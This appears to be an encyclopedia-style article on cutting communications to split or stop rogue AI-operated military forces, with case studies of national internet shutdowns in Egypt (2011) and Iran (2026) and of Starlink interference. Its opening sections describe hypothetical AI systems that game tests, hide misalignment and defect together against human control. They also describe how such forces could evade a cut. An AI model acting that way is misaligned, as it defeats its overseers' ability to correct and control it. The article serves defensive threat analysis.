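# Severing Communications to Fragment Coordinating Rogue AI Systems

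## The scenario, and what a cut would have to achieve

Severing communications is a proposed defence against a revolt by AI systems that operate weapons, patrols and supply lines. Machines that act together usually exchange information, so people who have lost command of them might still be able to cut the internet, mobile, satellite and radio links between them. The effect would depend on how the machines coordinate. They may stop if a distant computer steers them, but any that carry their own orders may keep fighting, and nobody could then call them off.

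AI-operated forces are military or police units in which AI systems direct the machines, with or without human supervision. Defection means that those AI systems stop obeying the people they work for and act against them. No such defection has happened, and the scenario rests on arguments about how AI systems learn and how widely governments and companies will use them.

### Where the scenario comes from

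Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). He argued that training keeps whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would also score well, since good scores lead to wider use, and it would game any test meant to expose it. It would behave well for as long as humans could recover from its misbehaviour. After that, it would have an incentive to misbehave. Christiano expected a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems go wrong together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response has to pass through the same automated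 institutions.

In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, Carl Shulman complained that its wording obscured the role of robot armies. Christiano conceded that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He still expected the failure to come before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose control.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, asks whether AI systems would win if they attacked humanity, leaving aside why they might attack. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first AI system with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. In his scenario, companies and governments spread these systems through the economy, perhaps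 to operate military drones and aircraft, and the systems wait until they can team up. Karnofsky compares this to a civil war, in which rebels avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they have a real chance of winning.

The essay is least detailed on how the systems would team up. In a footnote, Cold Takes suggests only that they could open email accounts and write to one another. But whether a plan to cut communications would work depends on this detail.

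In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a world in which AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, carry out ordinary law enforcement and would fight any war. One rogue system is a small problem there, because the others oppose it or report it. But if the systems defect together, humans lose the means to restore order. Each system therefore gains by defecting only if the rest defect too, much as in a coup. Christiano named several possible triggers for a joint defection: a war that weakens human control, a cascade in which early misbehaviour makes success look likelier to the other systems, or messages in which systems tell each other that the time has come.

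These triggers depend on communications to different degrees. Messages need a link, and a cascade needs some way for systems to observe one another, so an early cut might keep a local defection from spreading. A war can act as a trigger without either, because the forces fighting it can see it for themselves. The cut could also backfire by acting as a trigger itself, because a national blackout would weaken human control and every system in the country would notice it.

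Some people doubt that a joint defection is likely, even where it is possible. One reader of the 2019 post objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would police each other. The reader added that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that this does not make it probable. Another reader answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong arrangement between them. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. He also thought, in early 2023, that people would probably cope if every deep-learning system then running turned on them.

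### Stopping, splitting and containing

Suppose an AI system runs a hundred armed drones and the depot that recharges and rearms them, and the system has defected. People who propose cutting its communications may want any of three results.

The most ambitious goal of a cut is to stop the machines. The drones would land, circle or fall, the depot would not relaunch them, and the fighting would end without anyone having to shoot them down.

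A more modest aim is to split the rogue systems into groups that human forces can defeat one by one. If the defenders can shoot down thirty drones in a single raid, a hundred arriving together would overwhelm them, but they could handle five groups of twenty arriving hours apart. The drones would still be armed and flying after the split, so human forces would have to shoot them down. In the defection scenario, humans have lost most of their automated forces and must rely on crewed aircraft, artillery and soldiers, which need radios and networks of their own. It therefore matters a great deal whether the cut is a blackout, which removes communications for everyone in an area, including those who ordered it, or a selective cut, which removes only one side's communications.

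Containment, meaning keeping the AI system from copying itself to computers elsewhere, is a separate problem. People often suggest that humans could solve it by just unplugging the servers. Karnofsky replied in Cold Takes that AI systems could find human allies to rent servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. Vermeer (2025) considered the global version of unplugging, shutting down the whole internet, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND.

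A cut can contain the AI system without achieving any other aim. If engineers sever the depot's outside cable in time, the system can no longer send out copies of itself by that route, but the hundred drones may keep exchanging radio messages with the depot. Jamming the radios instead could ground the drones but leave the cable open for copies to get out. Against armed units already in the field, the aims that matter are stopping and splitting them, and both depend on disrupting the links those units use.

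### The layers at which links can be cut

Those links run through several layers, and each requires a different method to cut. Most experience with these methods comes from governments that have cut off their own populations' communications. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital rights group Access Now, classifies the methods and where they act, from submarine cables to a single mobile phone tower.

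Cutting physical cables is the bluntest method. It immediately stops all traffic on a line until somebody repairs it. During Malawi's 2019 elections, saboteurs cut fibre-optic lines with an axe while officials were sending in the results. Turning off the electricity also cuts an area's communications, but it shuts down everything else there that needs power. How much a cable cut achieves depends on how many other cables there are. Tunisia, by Björksten's account, relied on a single submarine cable for all its international traffic, whereas a country with many connections is much harder to isolate. Even a serious fault may leave some traffic flowing. *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a quarterly review by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that traffic from the Republic of Congo fell 82 per cent below its expected level in January 2026 after an incident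 on one submarine cable.

At the routing layer, each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. In a route withdrawal, networks stop making these announcements, and traffic for their addresses no longer arrives. During a coup attempt in January 2019, Gabon went offline for 28 hours and about three-quarters of its address space disappeared from the announcements. The method suits whole countries better than towns. Changes take time to spread, and Björksten points out that many routing protocols automatically route around gaps.

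A government can also leave the routes in place and filter the traffic, which makes exceptions easy. Engineers draw up a whitelist of users or terminals that stay connected while all others lose service. Cloudflare concluded that Iran had done something like this in early 2026, because Iranian networks kept announcing their addresses while traffic fell to well under one per cent of its earlier level.

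Mobile networks belong to licensed operators, and a regulator can order them to suspend service. Uganda's regulator did so on 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election, and domestic traffic through the country's internet exchange point dropped from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Operators can also switch off one tower and leave the next one running. Someone with no authority over the operators can set up an impostor tower, which phones connect to as if it were real, but its range is usually no more than five kilometres.

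Satellite links and local radio both bypass all these layers. Both can be jammed, which means drowning the signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Jamming can be used against any wireless technology, and the area it covers depends largely on the transmitter's power. Local radio has no company behind it that could be ordered to shut it down. The hardest form to silence is a mesh network, in which radios relay one another's traffic without a central station, so if one radio is destroyed, the others can pass messages around the gap. However, Björksten warns that users of civilian WiFi and Bluetooth meshes cannot feasibly keep hostile devices from joining.

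The hundred drones might use several layers at once, with a satellite link to a distant data centre, mobile data to the depot and a mesh network among themselves. Shutting down the internet and the phone network would not disrupt the mesh.

Many of these methods also require authority over the network. Björksten lists the options left to rebels and criminals, who lack that authority: sabotage, impostor infrastructure, and attacks that flood or jam a service. If AI systems came to run the telephone companies as well as the army, human commanders could be limited to the same options.

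### Four ways of acting together

Military writers already classify drone swarms by how the drones are coordinated. The defence site War on the Rocks distinguishes four methods: a central planner that assigns tasks to every machine, a hierarchy with squad leaders, consensus through voting or auctions, and emergent coordination, in which each machine reacts to the others as animals in a swarm do. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that as a swarm grows, people have to command it as a whole instead of steering each machine (CNAS 2015).

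Those categories describe a swarm that is working normally. Predicting what happens after a cut requires knowing which decisions need a live link, so the categories change slightly to remote control, message exchange, prior instructions, and coordination without messages.

Under remote control, an AI system in a data centre watches video from all hundred drones, picks the targets and tells the depot which drones to rearm, so each drone needs a live link to act. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the same arrangement within a swarm, where one robot serves as central controller and the others collaborate only through it. A cut should work very well here, provided it falls between the drones and whatever is steering them. All hundred drones would lose contact with their operator, a state called lost link, and the attack would end within minutes. If the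 controlling computer is in the depot, shutting down the national internet doesn't break the link, and the defenders have to jam the depot's radio or destroy the building. A hierarchy requires more cuts, because ten squad leaders with ten drones each can carry on after losing the level above.

With message exchange, units decide for themselves but keep informing one another. Each drone chooses its own targets and broadcasts its choice, its position and its remaining ammunition, while the depot prepares for whichever drones are about to land. This requires onboard autonomy, meaning that a machine can navigate or attack using only the computer it carries. Some drones in service already have it. A cut should degrade this kind of force without stopping it. Six drones might hit one truck while none attacks the next, or thirty might arrive at the depot together and have to wait for chargers. The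 loss may be worse than the design suggests. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms* warns that aircraft that constantly trade data can come to depend on it too heavily.

Splitting such a force cleanly is harder than disrupting it. A hundred drones can form up to 4,950 direct links, and to divide them into two groups of fifty, the defenders have to break every link between the groups, up to 2,500 of them. One surviving relay would reconnect the groups. Jamming would have to cover the whole space between them and continue until human forces had dealt with at least one group.

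Prior instructions are orders or goals that units received before the cut. Each drone holds a list of targets, a timetable and a rule for what to do when a target is missing, and the depot has a standing order to rearm whatever lands. UNIDIR notes that designers can give robots an internal library of pre-programmed behaviours, so that a human only needs to name the one to carry out. A cut made after the orders go out should change little at first, and the drones fly the first day's raids as planned. Over the following days, the plan becomes outdated because targets move and no one can send new ones, and the depot uses up its stock. The cut also prevents recall. If humans regain control of the AI system on the second day, they cannot tell the drones to stop. A cut an hour before the orders go out is therefore far more effective than the same cut an hour later.

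Units that reason alike can make matching choices without exchanging messages, and this kind of coordination leaves the least to attack. In the same way, two friends who lose each other at a station may both go to the main clock, each expecting the other to think of it. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point, and Christiano used the term for the moment when AI systems might all see that others were defecting. A hundred drones running copies of one model could each work out that the depot at dawn is the natural place and time to regroup. A cut should not prevent this and might even serve as the starting signal, since every drone would detect it at the same moment.

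This kind of coordination works only as far as the drones have the same information, and drones over different towns soon see different things. It also suits gathering in one place better than dividing up work, because a hundred drones that reason identically about a hundred targets may all pick the same one. A shared rule, such as drone 37 taking target 37, solves that problem, but then every drone must hold the same numbered list, which is a prior instruction.

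Real forces would probably mix these methods. The drones might fly under remote control while the satellite link holds and switch to stored orders when it fails, so cutting the link would leave them operating on their own instead of stopping them. Whoever orders a cut has to know what the machines do when they lose contact, and after a defection the AI system in charge may already have rewritten that part of their programming.

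## Egypt, 2011: a national cut and protests that spread out

In January 2011 the Egyptian government disconnected almost the whole country from the internet to stop protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The protests began on 25 January. The internet and mobile networks went down on the night of the 27th, and internet service returned on 2 February. Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Network engineers recorded the cut almost minute by minute, but political scientists still disagree about how it affected the crowds.

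### How Egypt went offline

Egypt had about 80 million people, 23 million of them internet users, but only a few companies connected them to the rest of the world. The state owned most of the infrastructure, and nearly all the undersea cables led to one building in Cairo, the Ramses Exchange. In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from public archives of route announcements.

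At 20:00 GMT on 27 January, the archives showed 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Small losses began at 20:24 and totaled 236 blocks over the next two hours. The main withdrawal began at 22:12, just after midnight in Cairo, and removed about 2,500 blocks within 20 minutes. By 23:30, only 176 were left.

Egypt probably had no central switch for turning off the internet. Cowie (2011), in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, a post for the monitoring company Renesys, noticed that the providers had gone down one after another and inferred that officials had telephoned them in turn. Telecom Egypt went first, according to iTnews' *Egypt's net ruled by phone, not kill switch*. Raya followed a minute later, and then Link Egypt, Etisalat Misr and Internet Egypt at intervals of four to six minutes. The phone calls are a guess from this timing, and Dainotti and colleagues warned that the sequence of decisions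 cannot be safely inferred from the sequence of withdrawals. The authorities did order the shutdown. Vodafone Egypt said in a statement, reprinted in Gizmodo's *How Egypt Turned Off the Internet*, that they had the legal right to issue the order and that the company had to comply.

A few calls were enough because a few companies, all under one government, controlled the routes. Nobody has that authority over the whole internet, which is one reason the global shutdown RAND has studied would be much harder.

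One provider, Noor Data Networks, stayed online with all 83 of its address blocks. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank, and observers speculated that the government had spared Noor to keep them connected. If so, the whitelist was crude, because it covered anyone who could get a connection through Noor. The American University in Cairo bought service from both Raya and Noor. Squarcella showed in *Three Case Studies on the Egyptian Disconnection* that the addresses of the university's website disappeared along with Raya and came back a few days later through Noor. On 31 January, at 20:46 GMT, Noor's 83 blocks also went offline, almost simultaneously.

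The shutdown had other gaps. Addresses in IPv6, the newer numbering system, kept their routes, probably because the operators overlooked them. Some of Telecom Egypt's addresses remained reachable through Telecom Italia. People could still make voice calls, and Google ran a service that let them post on Twitter by telephone. The mobile shutdown was shorter than the internet one. Vodafone reported an order to suspend service until 29 January. The government also made Vodafone send its customers nationalistic text messages, despite the company's protests.

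The routes came back as quickly as they had gone. The first reappeared at 09:29 GMT on 2 February, and by 09:56 more than 2,500 blocks were visible again. The OECD estimated that the outage cost $18 million a day. An Egyptian court ordered Mubarak and two members of his government to pay 540 million Egyptian pounds for the damage. Egypt Independent reported that another court later annulled the ruling because it found that the cut had been in the public interest.

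### Why the counts differ

Cowie reported about 3,500 withdrawn routes, more than the total Dainotti and colleagues found before the cut. Other monitors' counts were also lower than Cowie's. CircleID's *Internet in Egypt Offline* (2011) gives 2,903 blocks on 27 January and 327 early the next morning. RIPE NCC, the European address registry, followed 3,089, according to its *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January*.

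Engineers on the mailing list of NANOG, a North American group of network operators, puzzled over the figure of 3,500 routes. One pointed out that the African address registry listed only 122 allocations of ordinary addresses for Egypt. Engineers explained the difference in their replies. A provider can split one large block of addresses and announce each piece as a separate route. Some networks in Egypt use addresses registered on other continents, and some monitors count any address that a location database places in Egypt, even if the database is wrong. Egyptian providers also announce blocks that belong to their customers.

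Renesys probably used a broader definition of an Egyptian route than the others, but it did not describe its method in enough detail to confirm this. The monitors agree much more closely on the share of routes lost. Renesys put it at 93 per cent, CircleID at 88 and later 91, and the figures from Dainotti and colleagues work out at 94.

### Traffic that still got out

Withdrawing a route keeps traffic from reaching an address, but it doesn't stop a computer at that address from sending. If the cable still works and the local router still has a route for outgoing traffic, a packet can leave Egypt and arrive in California, but the reply can't get back.

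Dainotti and colleagues could see this because the University of California, San Diego, runs a "network telescope", a range of mostly unassigned addresses that makes up 1/256th of the older, still dominant address system. Nobody has a good reason to send anything there, so what arrives comes mainly from malicious software, attacks and mistakes. Much of the traffic came from Conficker, a worm that had been spreading among Windows computers since 2008. An infected machine tries random addresses to find others to infect, and its packets carry its own address, so the researchers could tell which ones came from Egypt.

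Conficker traffic from Egypt fell during the blackout but never stopped. Some of it came from the few networks that still had routes. The rest came from networks that could still send traffic out, even though traffic from outside Egypt could no longer reach them.

A second kind of infected computer behaved differently. On 31 January, thousands of these machines around the world began a coordinated scan for one service, apparently on the orders of whoever controlled them. Those in Egypt took no visible part until the routes returned on 2 February, when they joined in and this category of traffic rose far above its level before the blackout. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that the Egyptian machines had lost contact with their controller and received its orders once they were back online.

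These infected computers are the closest parallel in the Egyptian case to hostile machines whose communications have been cut. The blackout barely affected Conficker's scanning, which ran on prior instructions, but it suspended the coordinated scan, which depended on remote control. Nobody had cleaned the machines during the blackout, so they resumed scanning as soon as they could receive commands again. A cut against AI-operated forces would likewise only give human forces time, which they would have to use to disarm the machines.

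Because traffic can still flow out, it also matters which side of the cut the controller is on. Suppose that an AI system in a foreign data centre steers a hundred drones over Egypt through the Egyptian internet. After a route withdrawal, the drones' video could still leave the country, but remote control would fail because no orders could come in. If the data centre were in Egypt and the drones abroad, orders could go out, but the system would receive no video and no confirmation that they had arrived. Most internet software can't send data one way because it waits for an answer first, but programmers can write software that doesn't wait. Units inside the cut area could also keep broadcasting their positions and intentions to units outside, though they would receive no replies.

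To close the gap, engineers have to block outgoing packets as well or break the link. Libya's government used packet filtering a few weeks after Egypt's shutdown. During Libya's longest outage, in March 2011, all of its routes stayed visible while traffic from the country collapsed. Traffic from a foreign satellite provider's Libyan customers had also plunged during the first outages, and Dainotti and colleagues suspected jamming.

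Accounts differ on whether anyone in Egypt also broke the links physically. Gizmodo quoted Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a network specialist, at the time as calling the lost routes "the symptom, not the cause" and saying that someone had simply unplugged the cables. The New York Times later described a debate over whether engineers at the Ramses Exchange had changed the routing software or cut the power to the routers. Mohamed (2011), a senior network engineer at Noor, answered on the NANOG list that both the routing sessions and the physical links had gone down.

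The telescope data suggest that both sides were partly right. Packets can't cross an unplugged cable, so the networks that kept sending must have had working links. But Noor's traffic stopped at the moment its routes disappeared, which fits what Mohamed reported. Cowie noted on the first night that the big fibre lines carrying traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed unaffected. Providers probably carried out the order in different ways.

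In a second message, Mohamed said that the routing sessions between networks inside Egypt had all stayed up. This was little help to protesters, since Facebook and Twitter ran on servers abroad. But a force whose depot and drones were both in the country could have kept exchanging messages over the domestic internet throughout the five-day blackout, which was widely described as total.

### What happened to the protests in Cairo

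Until 27 January, the crowds in Cairo had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th, with phones and internet down, the protests grew and people came out all over the city. By six in the evening they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (2017) that the blackout helped to spread the protests out. He compared the first day of protest, 25 January, when communications mostly worked, with 28 January, when they did not. He used dozens of emails that organisers had sent before the first protest, and followed events on the 25th minute by minute. Slee (2011), who reviewed an early draft, reports that Hassanpour counted eight separate protests in different parts of Cairo on the 28th, in place of the single gathering at Tahrir.

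The draft, as quoted by Poynter (2011), gave three reasons: the blackout drew in people who had not known or cared about the unrest, forced people to go out and talk face to face, and decentralised the rebellion because people had to find new ways of communicating.

This argument uses a threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. For example, a woman might go out if a quarter of her contacts do. She knows four people in her street, two of whom are protesting, and eight people online, none of whom are. Two out of twelve is 17 per cent, so she stays at home. When the internet goes down, she hears only from her street, where the share is 50 per cent, so she goes out. A dense network can therefore discourage people from protesting by connecting them to many others who are not, and cutting it can lead local groups to start.

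A blackout can also lower the share. If her street is quiet and four of her eight online contacts are protesting, the share falls from 33 per cent before the cut to zero after it. In the model, therefore, whether a blackout spreads unrest depends on where the active people are and who can see them.

A comparison of two days in one city also cannot isolate the effect of the blackout. 28 January was a Friday, when noon prayers bring crowds to mosques all over Cairo, and organisers had called for mass protests that day. The movement was already growing. *The Arab Spring* (2012), which models a revolution much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease, gives the simpler explanation that the protests were so large by the time of the shutdown that nobody needed the internet to know about them. On that view, the cut came too late to help or hinder the protests much. Slee found Hassanpour's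 explanation possible but was not convinced, and thought his survey of earlier revolutions proved little either way.

Researchers who agree that the cut backfired also disagree about where it sent people. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, argued that it pushed sympathisers who had been following events online to join the occupation of Tahrir Square, which would have concentrated the protest. But social media can also spread protests. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, studied 13.2 billion microblog posts and found that the posts considerably widened the geographical reach of protests and strikes in China between 2009 and 2017, despite heavy censorship, so a cut might have kept those protests local.

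It seems safe to say that the blackout failed to stop the protests and that they spread out while it was in force, but how much of that spread the blackout caused is still unclear.

### Shutdowns in India and phone masts in Iraq

India offers many more cases, since its state governments have ordered about half of the world's known shutdowns. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) tested statistically how shutdowns affected collective action there. Shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent action than in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that a peaceful demonstration takes more communication and coordination than a riot, so people who lose network access turn to the tactic that still works. It made little difference whether a protest had organisers or was "leaderless". When the state used violence during a shutdown, peaceful protest increased.

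These are associations. Officials order shutdowns when they expect trouble, so some of the violence would have happened anyway. Even so, the Indian evidence does not support the idea that a cut calms unrest. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that a cut weakens the forms of action that need the most coordination and does not affect the others.

*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) examined the opposite case, how insurgent attacks in Iraq changed as mobile coverage arrived. It used the dates and locations of 2,416 phone masts and military records of 168,730 attacks on Iraqi and coalition forces between 2004 and 2009. Land-title disputes and slow officials made the exact month a mast went live fairly random, so local violence is unlikely to have determined the timing.

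They looked first at whole districts, where more masts meant fewer attacks. Then they compared masts that brought coverage to new areas with masts that only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell only around the masts that brought new coverage, by about 40 per cent of the average level. If some other change had been reducing violence, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of mast.

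The result is surprising because insurgents liked mobile phones. They used them to coordinate and to set off bombs, spared the phone network while attacking water and electricity, and threatened phone companies that were slow to put up masts. But phones also let civilians report insurgents safely and privately, and let the army listen in. Shapiro and Weidmann think the civilians' tips mattered more. Intercepted calls help forces hunt down senior insurgents, who move around, so interception should reduce violence across a district rather than around each mast. Tips are about the neighbourhood, so they should reduce violence both around each mast and across the district. Shapiro and Weidmann found reductions at both levels. When American forces helped restore coverage west of Fallujah in 2007, after two years without it, intelligence from local opponents of the insurgents increased dramatically.

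This suggests that cutting off phones in Iraq would have increased the violence, though a sudden blackout is not simply the reverse of building a network over five years. Pierskalla and Hollenbach, whose 2013 study Shapiro and Weidmann discuss, found the opposite pattern in Africa. They divided the continent into squares 55 kilometres across and found that new coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict in the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Journalists hear about more incidents in places with phones, which may explain part of the increase. Some of it may also be real, because many African governments had little ability to act on tips.

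Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, attribute the disagreement to two competing effects of phones, which help rebels coordinate but also help civilians inform on them. Which effect is larger depends on how much each side relies on the network. In Afghanistan the Taliban feared informers so much that they forced operators to switch off their masts at night. The studies also measure different outcomes: dispersal in Cairo, rioting in India and bombings in Iraq. A cut could easily make a movement both worse organised and more violent.

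### How far crowds resemble armed machines

Much of what happened in Cairo has no counterpart among machines. A blackout can bring people into the street by making them angry, curious or worried about their families, but it can't add drones to a fleet of a hundred. Two of Hassanpour's three reasons, that the blackout drew in bystanders and that people had to meet face to face, are about recruiting people, so they don't apply to machines.

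Dispersal is more relevant, because one aim of a cut is to split a rogue force. In Cairo, dispersal helped the protesters, because police who could contain one square could not contain eight protests. Splitting a rogue force would also make things worse if five groups of drones attacked five towns in the same hour and the defenders could reach only one. The Indian pattern may also carry over in part. A cut should hamper a massed raid that needs precise timing, but a drone can still attack whatever is nearest without coordinating with the others.

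The lesson from Iraq probably applies most directly. People can report drones landing at a depot or armed robots on a road only if their phones work, so a selective cut would preserve reports that a blackout would prevent.

The threshold model might also describe the AI systems in Christiano's scenario that have not yet defected and are watching what the others do. Suppose one system will defect once a third of the systems it can observe have defected. It observes thirty, of which two have defected, so it stays loyal. A blackout then leaves it in contact with only its five nearest neighbours, including both defectors. Now 40 per cent of the systems it observes have defected, so it defects too. Systems further away, which no longer see any defectors, stay loyal. An early blackout could therefore keep a revolt from spreading across the country but make it worse where it started.

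## Iran, 2026: the longest national blackout and the jamming of Starlink

Fifteen years after Egypt's five-day shutdown, the Iranian government cut most of its roughly 90 million people off from the global internet twice within two months, first to suppress protests and then during a war. Unlike Egypt's engineers, Iran's could keep chosen users online while cutting off everyone else. They also tried to jam Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX that bypasses Iran's networks.

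### Two shutdowns

Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025. At first the authorities slowed connections and cut mobile data only in certain areas, such as around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. On 8 January the protests grew sharply, and the Supreme National Security Council ordered a national shutdown, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Using data from the monitoring company Kentik, Madory found in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026) that traffic began to fall at 16:30 GMT and had almost ceased by 18:45.

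Text messages returned around 15 January and Google Search on the 18th, and traffic recovered more generally on the 27th. The first shutdown therefore lasted from 10 to about 20 days, depending on which of these counts as the end.

The second blackout began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Most traffic stopped at 07:06 GMT, as Madory (2026) reported in *Internet and Airstrikes*, and connectivity stayed at around 1 per cent of normal for weeks. The authorities began restoring service on 26 May. Two days later, Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that connectivity was at 86 per cent of its earlier level, according to the monitor NetBlocks, and traffic was at 40 per cent, according to Kentik. Both figures can be right, because NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect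 and Kentik measures how much data they transfer. Many people were back online with slow connections and no access to YouTube.

On 5 April, the blackout's 37th day, NetBlocks declared it the longest nation-scale shutdown on record, according to CP24's *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026). A week later, Tom's Hardware's *Iran's forced nationwide internet blackout becomes second-longest on record* (2026) ranked it second to Libya's 2011 shutdown, which lasted nearly six months, and suggested that NetBlocks had probably not started keeping records by then. Iran's shutdown ended after about 87 days, so it does rank second by duration. In *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026), Madory called it arguably the largest in history, since Iran has 15 times as many people as Libya had in 2011.

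### How the state stayed online

One state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, operates the gateway that carries nearly all of Iran's international traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that the filtering Cloudflare had inferred took place at this gateway. In both shutdowns, the company discarded traffic there and left Iran's main routes in place. Between 80 and 88 per cent of Iran's ordinary address blocks stayed visible to the rest of the world, about the same as usual. In a 2019 shutdown, the company also withdrew routes, and the share fell from 85 to 55 per cent.

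The exception in 2026 was IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Iran withdrew nearly all of its IPv6 routes about five hours before the main cut in January. Filterwatch thinks the aim was to push users onto the older system, which Iran's filters can inspect more easily.

Leaving the routes in place lets the government exempt individual users. Suppose an official and a student in Tehran use the same provider, and both try to reach a server in Germany. If the provider withdraws its routes, as Egypt's did, the server's replies can't get back to either of them. To reconnect the official, the provider has to announce the whole block of addresses again, which reconnects the student too. With Iran's method, the replies to both people reach the gateway, where a filter lets the official's through because the official is on a whitelist, and discards the student's. Exempting another user only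 requires a change to the list. Egypt's government could exempt only whole providers, such as Noor.

Iran whitelisted both services and people. The service whitelist restored Google Search to the public while most foreign sites stayed unreachable. "White SIM cards" gave unrestricted access to selected people, mainly officials, state media and government supporters. In March, a government spokeswoman admitted that the state was providing connections to "those who can better deliver the message" (Factnameh, 2026, *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran*). By April, state-backed operators were selling "Pro Internet" SIM cards to a wider but still limited group.

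Everyone else had the National Information Network, a domestic system Iran had been building for nearly 20 years. It carries banking, ride-hailing, messaging and government services on servers inside the country, so it can run without a foreign link. It kept running throughout the second shutdown, although Semafor's *Iran internet blackout enters 46th day, straining economy* (2026) described it as overwhelmed by demand.

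The first days of January were much closer to a true blackout. Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026) reports that the government shut down the domestic network and text messaging, limited telephone calls to a few hours a day, and disconnected many of the white SIM cards. Government websites were disrupted, and foreign readers could not open the sites of Iran's state news agencies. Factnameh found that most of the largest official media outlets had also lost their connections, while a small group, mostly tied to the Revolutionary Guards, kept posting.

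Madory compared the first ten days of each shutdown and found considerably more traffic in the second shutdown, because the exceptions were in place by then. A government that wants a selective cut therefore has to prepare it in advance. In the defection scenario, it would have to build the gateway and the whitelist before the AI systems revolt and keep both out of their control. Without the gateway and the whitelist, human commanders could make only the kind of cut that Iran made on 8 January, which also disconnected many of the state's own people.

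### The cost and the leaks

Cost was one reason for the move to whitelists. Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the damage from the January shutdown at $35.7 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware. Filterwatch gives a figure of 5 trillion tomans a day, which is the same amount at about 140,000 tomans to the dollar, so the two figures probably come from the same estimate. For the second shutdown, Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as high. At that rate, direct losses over 87 days would total $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. Airstrikes and an American blockade were damaging the economy at the same time, so the estimates can only be rough.

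People on the whitelist shared their access with others, and a drop in the remaining traffic on 15 March reportedly coincided with a crackdown on them. Filterwatch also reports that a decentralised messaging app running on the domestic network served hundreds of thousands of people during the January shutdown. In a conflict with AI-operated forces, hostile machines could likewise use any domestic network that human commanders left running for themselves, and a rogue AI system that had stolen a whitelisted account could also reach computers abroad.

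It was also hard to tell from outside how well the cut was working. Monitoring of route announcements showed almost no change. Scans by the company Censys found about 935,000 devices in Iran before the shutdowns and more than 3.3 million after each restoration. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at the gateway that was sending false replies, including from addresses that no device can use. Location databases placed some of the networks that appeared to survive the second shutdown in Iran, but their traffic travelled through foreign networks and never crossed the gateway. Anyone who cuts off a rogue AI system would need several independent measurements to know whether the cut had worked.

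### How Starlink works and how Iran interfered with it

Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres, and each one crosses the sky in a few minutes. A terminal on the ground has to keep a narrow radio beam pointed at one satellite and then switch to the next. The terminal needs its own position to aim the beam and the exact time to synchronise with the satellite, and it normally gets both from GPS.

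Interfering with GPS therefore weakens the connection without disrupting Starlink's own signal. The interference can be jamming or spoofing, which replaces the GPS signal with a false one. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes data from one terminal in Iran, which the technology expert Nariman Gharib published. The terminal was receiving clear signals from 18 GPS satellites, but its software had begun treating them as unreliable. This points to spoofing, because jamming would have left it with few satellites or none. The terminal switched to a less accurate way of finding its position, and its beam pointed about one degree off target. It lost 20 to 22 per cent of its data packets, compared with less than 1 per cent normally. Its connection was unstable for the full 24 minutes but never dropped completely.

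The other method is to jam the radio link between the terminal and the satellite. This is harder, because the jammer has to get noise into an antenna that picks up signals mainly from one part of the sky. Pultarova and Kim (2026), in *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People*, interviewed Volodymyr Stepanets, who has helped Ukrainian troops use Starlink. He said Russia's large, expensive jammers affect a zone only about ten kilometres across. They also have to be close to their targets, so an enemy can find and destroy them.

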